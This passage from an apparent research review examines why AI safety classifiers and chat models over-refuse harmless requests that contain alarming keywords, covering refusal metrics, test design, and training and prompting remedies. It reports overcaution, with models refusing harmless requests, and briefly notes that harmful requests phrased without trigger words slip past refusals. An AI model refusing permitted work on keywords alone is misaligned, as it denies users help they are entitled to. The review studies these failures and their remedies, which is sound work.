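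Guards may react to text they aren't supposed to judge. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 harmless replies with harmless requests and then with harmful ones, and asked the guards to judge only the replies. The share flagged rose by 31 percentage points for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. More context made the judgments worse here, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the harmful words in the requests from the effect of their meaning.

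### Refusals as a measure of judgment

Many of these experiments count refusals, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from harm judgments inside a model. If adding the word "bomb" makes a model refuse more often, the model may judge the request to be more harmful, or it may just be more inclined to refuse. Zhang and colleagues derived their direction from harm words and tested it on refusals, so their results fit both explanations. Asking the same models to rate how harmful each request is, with and without the added word, would help distinguish the two.

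The definition of a refusal also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues counted any reply in which the model said it could not or would not help, even if it then answered the question, but not replies that changed the subject without saying so. In other tests, the refusal may come from a separate classifier that some companies use to block requests. Jordan recorded these blocks separately, but an experimenter who doesn't could mistake words that trigger the classifier for words that make the assistant refuse.

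Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, show how misleading a refusal rate can be. They wrote 47 sets of three biology requests that describe the same protein-design task but name a different target. One target is harmless, one comes from a dangerous microbe and one is more dangerous still. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and three models refused more than half of the harmless requests. To measure how well a model distinguishes the levels of risk, the team used Youden's J:

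J = H − FA

J is the share of high-risk requests that a model refuses (H) minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses (FA). A model that refuses 95% of high-risk requests and 90% of harmless ones has a J of only 0.05, while one that refuses 80% and 5% has a J of 0.75, despite refusing far fewer requests. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.79, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting high-risk requests.

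J counts every refusal of a high-risk request as correct, which is debatable because the team wrote all the requests as legitimate research. It also doesn't account for replies that warn and then help, a pattern that half of the 18 most advanced models showed on the high-risk requests. But unlike a refusal rate, J separates a model's overall caution from its ability to tell high-risk requests from the rest.

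Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar problem when they compared 21 models. The rate of refusing harmless requests had a correlation of −0.03 with the rate of complying with harmful ones. They conclude that refusal rates provide essentially no information about how vulnerable a model is to harmful requests. But with so few models, a moderate relationship remains possible, since the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. Comparing individual models gives stronger evidence. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the harmful ones.

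### Test sets that a keyword detector could pass

The choice of test prompts can also hide a model's reliance on keywords. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests, 90 of which contain a trigger word, and 100 harmless ones, 10 of which do. A rule that flags every request with a trigger word would classify 180 of the 200 correctly. If all 200 contained a trigger word, as in a test built from pairs like XSTest's, the same rule would classify only 100 correctly. A high score on the first kind of test therefore doesn't show that a model understands the requests.

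Popular safety tests mostly use harmful requests that contain obvious trigger words. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the requests lack such words.

*RefusalBench* may have a milder form of this problem, even though its three versions of a task are otherwise alike. In one set, the high-risk request describes its target as a "toxin" and a "select agent", the official US term for certain dangerous microbes and toxins. A model could refuse this request because of those words alone, whatever the protein is. The team confirmed that no technical keyword appeared at only one level of risk, but a word that appears at more than one level can still be a strong clue to the risk.

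Researchers can check for such clues by training a simple classifier that sees only which words a text contains. To assemble their harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues started with about 161,000 candidates and trained the classifier to tell them from harmless prompts written in a similar style. They kept the half that were hardest for it to distinguish, then repeated the process. Keyword matching should work poorly on the remaining prompts. The procedure can also favor mislabeled prompts, because a harmless prompt mistakenly labeled harmful is hard to distinguish from other harmless ones. The team had three language models check whether each request was feasible but did not recheck whether it was harmful.

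## Reasoning and training aimed at making models use context

A model may misjudge a text because it lacks information about the situation or because it fails to use information it already has. Adding facts can only solve the first problem. To test for the second, researchers keep the information fixed and change the model's training or the steps it takes before answering.

*COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of models trained with and without context, found signs of both problems. The team had GPT-3.5 invent a speaker, a listener and a situation for each of thousands of potentially offensive statements, and explain what the statement implied. They trained a small Google model on these explanations, once with the contexts and once without. They tested both versions on 172 statements, each with one context that made it offensive and another that made it harmless.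 For example, praise for someone's English may be sincere from a language teacher but insulting from a white colleague to a Black one.

The model without context had to give the same answer both times, so it was right exactly half the time. The version with context was right 66.5% of the time. Its published precision and recall imply that it caught 99% of the offensive cases but still flagged about 66% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 received the same contexts and flagged about 89% of the harmless cases, so missing information was not its main obstacle. The small model's remaining false alarms may be partly due to its training statements, which all came from a collection tagged as offensive.

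### Quoting hateful words to object to them

Sometimes the text itself contains all the context a model needs to judge harm. Someone who calls "Jews are born greedy" a medieval stereotype is repeating hateful words to reject them. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can tell the difference. They paired hateful statements and misinformation with replies people had written to counter them.

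GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Its false alarm rate was 12% for replies about Jewish people and under 1% for replies about migrants. The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it answered this question incorrectly and 4.5% of those where it answered correctly. Confusing use with mention may therefore cause false alarms, although some replies may be harder to judge in both respects.

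The team tried three longer prompts. One added five worked examples, and another added an instruction that mentioning hateful language to debunk it is not hateful. The third, the full prompt, combined both and included the reasoning for each example and an instruction to think step by step. The last column below gives d′, the measure of how well a model separates harmful texts from harmless ones, calculated from the published rates.

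| GPT-4 | Harmful statements caught | Replies wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, plain prompt | 80.0% | 8.9% | 2.2 |
| Hate, examples | 79.8% | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| Hate, instruction | 79.8% | 5.4% | 2.4 |
| Hate, full prompt | 77.6% | 1.6% | 2.9 |
| Misinformation, plain prompt | 92.0% | 10.2% | 2.7 |
| Misinformation, examples | 86.1% | 5.3% | 2.7 |
| Misinformation, instruction | 89.6% | 7.3% | 2.7 |
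| Misinformation, full prompt | 89.6% | 4.2% | 3.0 |

Giving GPT-4 only the examples or only the instruction made it more lenient on misinformation, but no better at distinguishing misinformation from other content. The full prompt made it better at identifying both misinformation and hate speech. The hate speech figures are imprecise, however, because the reported changes are consistent with a drop from only 23 false alarms to 4.

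This design separates the effect of examples from that of an instruction, which the slur experiment could not do because its worked examples always came with information about the author. The design can't isolate the effect of reasoning, which would require a prompt with the same instruction and examples but no reasoning steps.

Gligorić and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 showed similar patterns, but its results on misinformation were worse. On misinformation, the full prompt removed 73% of the model's false alarms but also 27% of its correct flags. The model's d′ stayed at about 1.9, so the prompt only made it more lenient. On hate speech, its d′ rose from about 2.0 to 2.6.

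The prompts may also have taught the models to look for new keywords. Both harmless examples in the hate speech prompt are explicit objections, and one calls a claim "incredibly ignorant". The test contained only harmful statements and replies to them, so a model could do well by looking for words of disagreement. Even with the plain prompt, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes on replies with blunt words such as "fake" and "lies". Hateful posts phrased as objections would be a harder test, and Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people could phrase harmful content this way to escape moderation.

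### Describing a request before answering it

Another approach is to have one model describe the request before a second model responds to it. In *Learning to Extract Context for Context-Aware LLM Inference* (Kim, Caccia and colleagues, 2025), a small model writes a note on what the user wants, what is unclear, what the risks are and whether to answer. The second model receives the request and the note. The note adds no facts about the user because the small model sees only the request. If the note helps, the second model was probably not making full use of the request without it.

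The team trained a note-writing model called ContextLens by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. During training, another model received the note and part of the request, and tried to reconstruct the whole request and answer it. The reward was

R = SIM(p_d, p) + Safe(r_g) + Safe(r_d)

SIM measures how closely the reconstruction p_d matches the original request *p*. Safe is 1 if a reply answers a harmless request or refuses a harmful one, and 0 otherwise. Both ContextLens's own reply, r_g, and the other model's reply, r_d, get a Safe score. Notes that copied most of the request received no reward.

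With these notes, four models answered fewer of the harmful requests in a set called SafetyInstruct, by an average of 5.6 percentage points. Nearly all of the drop comes from Llama 3 8B, whose rate fell from 22.7% to 1.6%. The other three models changed by less than one point each, and one of them got slightly worse.

Kim and colleagues also report a 6.2-point improvement in balance on XSTest and WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless prompts with misleading framing. They define balance as the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts that a model doesn't fully answer and the share of harmless prompts that it does. A model can improve its balance by refusing more, so the improvement is not evidence that alarming words had less influence. On XSTest, Llama 3 went from answering 45% of the harmful prompts to 4.5%, but it also answered fewer of the harmless ones, down from 90% to 82.4%.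 One other model also answered fewer harmless prompts, and the remaining two answered more.

In a simpler and more informative comparison from the same study, GPT-4o wrote its own notes, with no extra training, before answering the WildJailbreak prompts. It fully answered 19% of the harmful prompts, compared with 53% without notes, while the share of harmless prompts it answered fell only from 99% to 96%. Its balance rose from 64 to 88, compared with 78 when it used ContextLens's notes. The model and the available information were the same with and without its own notes, so GPT-4o had been failing to use something it already had. But the instructions for writing a note mention risks and ask for a decision on whether to refuse. GPT-4o may have been reacting to the mention of risks, or following the decision in the note, rather than using a better description of the request.

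Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, tested a prompt without any such reminder. They asked five safety-trained models to answer XSTest questions, either directly or after explaining the question step by step. The prompts were otherwise the same, so added facts or examples can't account for the difference in results. All five models answered more of the harmless questions when they explained them first. Gemma 7B answered 68% instead of 52%, and Llama 2 7B answered 94% instead of 84%. No model's rate of answering harmful questions rose by more than one percentage point, but the models tested are small and old.

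### Training models to identify the user's aim

If reasoning about a request helps, developers could train a model to do it well. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) introduces AIMS, a dataset for this purpose. Six students read 1,275 difficult prompts and wrote 1,724 annotations, each with a one-sentence description of what the user wanted and a harm label. The students saw only the prompt, so their descriptions contain a human reading of the request but no outside information about the user.

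The team compared ways of getting Llama 3.1 8B to judge harm. The table gives F1 for harmful prompts, averaged over two other datasets.

| | Label only | User's aim, then label |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0.631 | 0.670 |
| Prompt asking for reasoning | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Training on AIMS | 0.668 | 0.750 |

Training on aims and labels worked much better than training on labels alone. Without training, asking for the aim or for reasoning did not produce a comparable gain. The comparison between the two trained versions is unusually clear because both learned from the same prompts and the team tried the same six learning rates for each.

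On prompts with more than one annotation, annotators agreed only moderately on whether a prompt was harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Some disagreement was inevitable because the team had chosen prompts that a group of classifiers rated between 35% and 65% likely to be harmful. The labels were still useful for training. In a separate comparison that kept the prompts and the training method fixed, replacing the original labels with the students' labels raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the students' descriptions of the aims raised it to 0.822.

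The evidence that stating an aim helps more than reasoning alone is weaker. The team trained smaller models to imitate explanations written by larger ones. The explanations came with no stated aim, an aim written by the larger model, or an aim written by a person. A version with an aim did best in 9 of the 12 model pairs, but because two of the three versions had an aim, one of them would do best in about 8 pairs by chance.

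On XSTest, training on aims and labels barely changed F1, from 0.904 to 0.908. Reinforcement learning gave a larger improvement, but only when the reward depended on both the label and how well the model's stated aim matched the human one. F1 was then 0.958, higher than the 0.920 of the much larger GPT-5.4. With a reward for correct labels alone, F1 was 0.904, even though the model also reasoned and stated an aim before giving a label, so stating an aim was not enough to improve its judgments on XSTest.

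The reward for accurate aims helped less elsewhere. Average F1 across the five test sets rose from 0.818 to 0.836, but F1 fell slightly on two of them. Ten runs of another training method in the study had a standard deviation of 0.010, so part of this difference could be chance. Another language model decided whether the aims matched, and it agreed with a human expert on only 74% of the cases they both judged.

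Ferrao and colleagues also examined the errors that the model with ordinary training on aims and labels made on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot. Slightly more than half of the 252 errors were false alarms, and they attribute many of these to words that sound harmful. For example, the model correctly described the aim of "Impersonate a data scientist" but labeled the request harmful. The version with reinforcement learning wrote the same description and labeled the request safe.

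In this case, the model had the right description but didn't base its label on that description. Such cases were rare. Of the 71 ToxicChat false alarms that reinforcement learning corrected, only six had descriptions with more than half their words in common. The team identified the keyword errors by reading them and didn't swap any words to check.

### How training ties a word to refusal

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, looked for the source of such errors in the answers used to train models. A typical refusal in training data has a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones, and varied the answers to the harmful requests. The model answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions when those training answers had both parts, and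 71% when they had only the explanation. The model trained only on explanations answered no more than 6% of the harmful requests in either of two test sets.

To test whether a model links the stock refusal to particular words, Kim and Kim chose the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained five versions of the model on the same harmful requests, one version for each word. In each version, they added a stock refusal only to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained that version's word. The other answers had only an explanation. They tested every version on 50 harmless questions for each word. The middle column shows the average for the four versions trained with a stock refusal for a different word.

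| Harmless questions containing | Answered, no stock refusals | Answered, refusals tied to another word | Answered, refusals tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drug" | 80% | 83.0% | 70% |
| "kill" | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| "money" | 60% | 42.0% | 36% |
| "steal" | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| "shoot" | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

For each of the five words, the version with stock refusals tied to that word answered the fewest questions. If the choice of word made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 3,000. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in existing data, because Kim and Kim created the association themselves and kept the requests the same.

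The effect is smaller than it looks when compared with the first column. Answers to questions about money fell from 60% to 36%, but they fell to 42% even when the stock refusals were tied to other words. Only six points, or three questions out of 50, are specific to "money". Across the five words, the specific effect averages about 11 points. The experiment used one model and did not test whether information about the user or the situation would weaken the association.

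The stock statement does not have to express a refusal. After Kim and Kim trained a model on explanations that all began with "Thank you for asking!", it answered only 44% of XSTest's harmless questions. A fixed opening may make it easier for a model to link certain words to a whole type of answer. The model answered 80% of the harmless questions after training on explanations that named the requested action, compared with 66% after training on explanations that referred only to "this kind of behavior". Specific explanations may teach a model which action is the problem rather than which words tend to precede a refusal.

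Si and colleagues also changed the training answers. They trained 15 models on 1,800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones, with or without an explanation before each refusal. Either the model itself or GPT-4 wrote the explanations. Averages over the 15 models, calculated from the published results, are:

| XSTest questions answered | No explanation | Model's own explanation | GPT-4's explanation |
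|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 74% | 85% | 91% |
| Harmful | 3.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

All 15 models answered more of the harmless questions when given explanations, whether these came from GPT-4 or from the models themselves. The models' own explanations added no knowledge from a stronger model, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on GPT-4.

Some of the benefit of training on explanations may come from the order of the answer, since an explanation at the start also moves the stock refusal away from the opening. In Kim and Kim's experiment, moving the refusal from the beginning of the answer to the end raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 60%, with almost no change in wording. Even when Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to the test questions, models trained on stock refusals answered far fewer harmless questions than models trained on explanations alone.

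Si and colleagues conclude that training with explanations reduces reliance on sensitive words, but their direct evidence is a test of five prompts on Llama 2 7B. They replaced a sensitive word with a neutral one, such as "kill" with "love", and measured how much the probability of the words in a refusal fell. The drop was smaller in the model trained with explanations.

According to the paper, the five prompts come from XSTest's harmless questions, but its figures show requests about killing a person, laundering money, making cocaine, planning an assassination and stealing a PlayStation. Replacing "kill" with "love" in a question about killing a person changes the correct answer, so a good model should react strongly to the change. A weaker reaction could mean the model had become worse at detecting harm.
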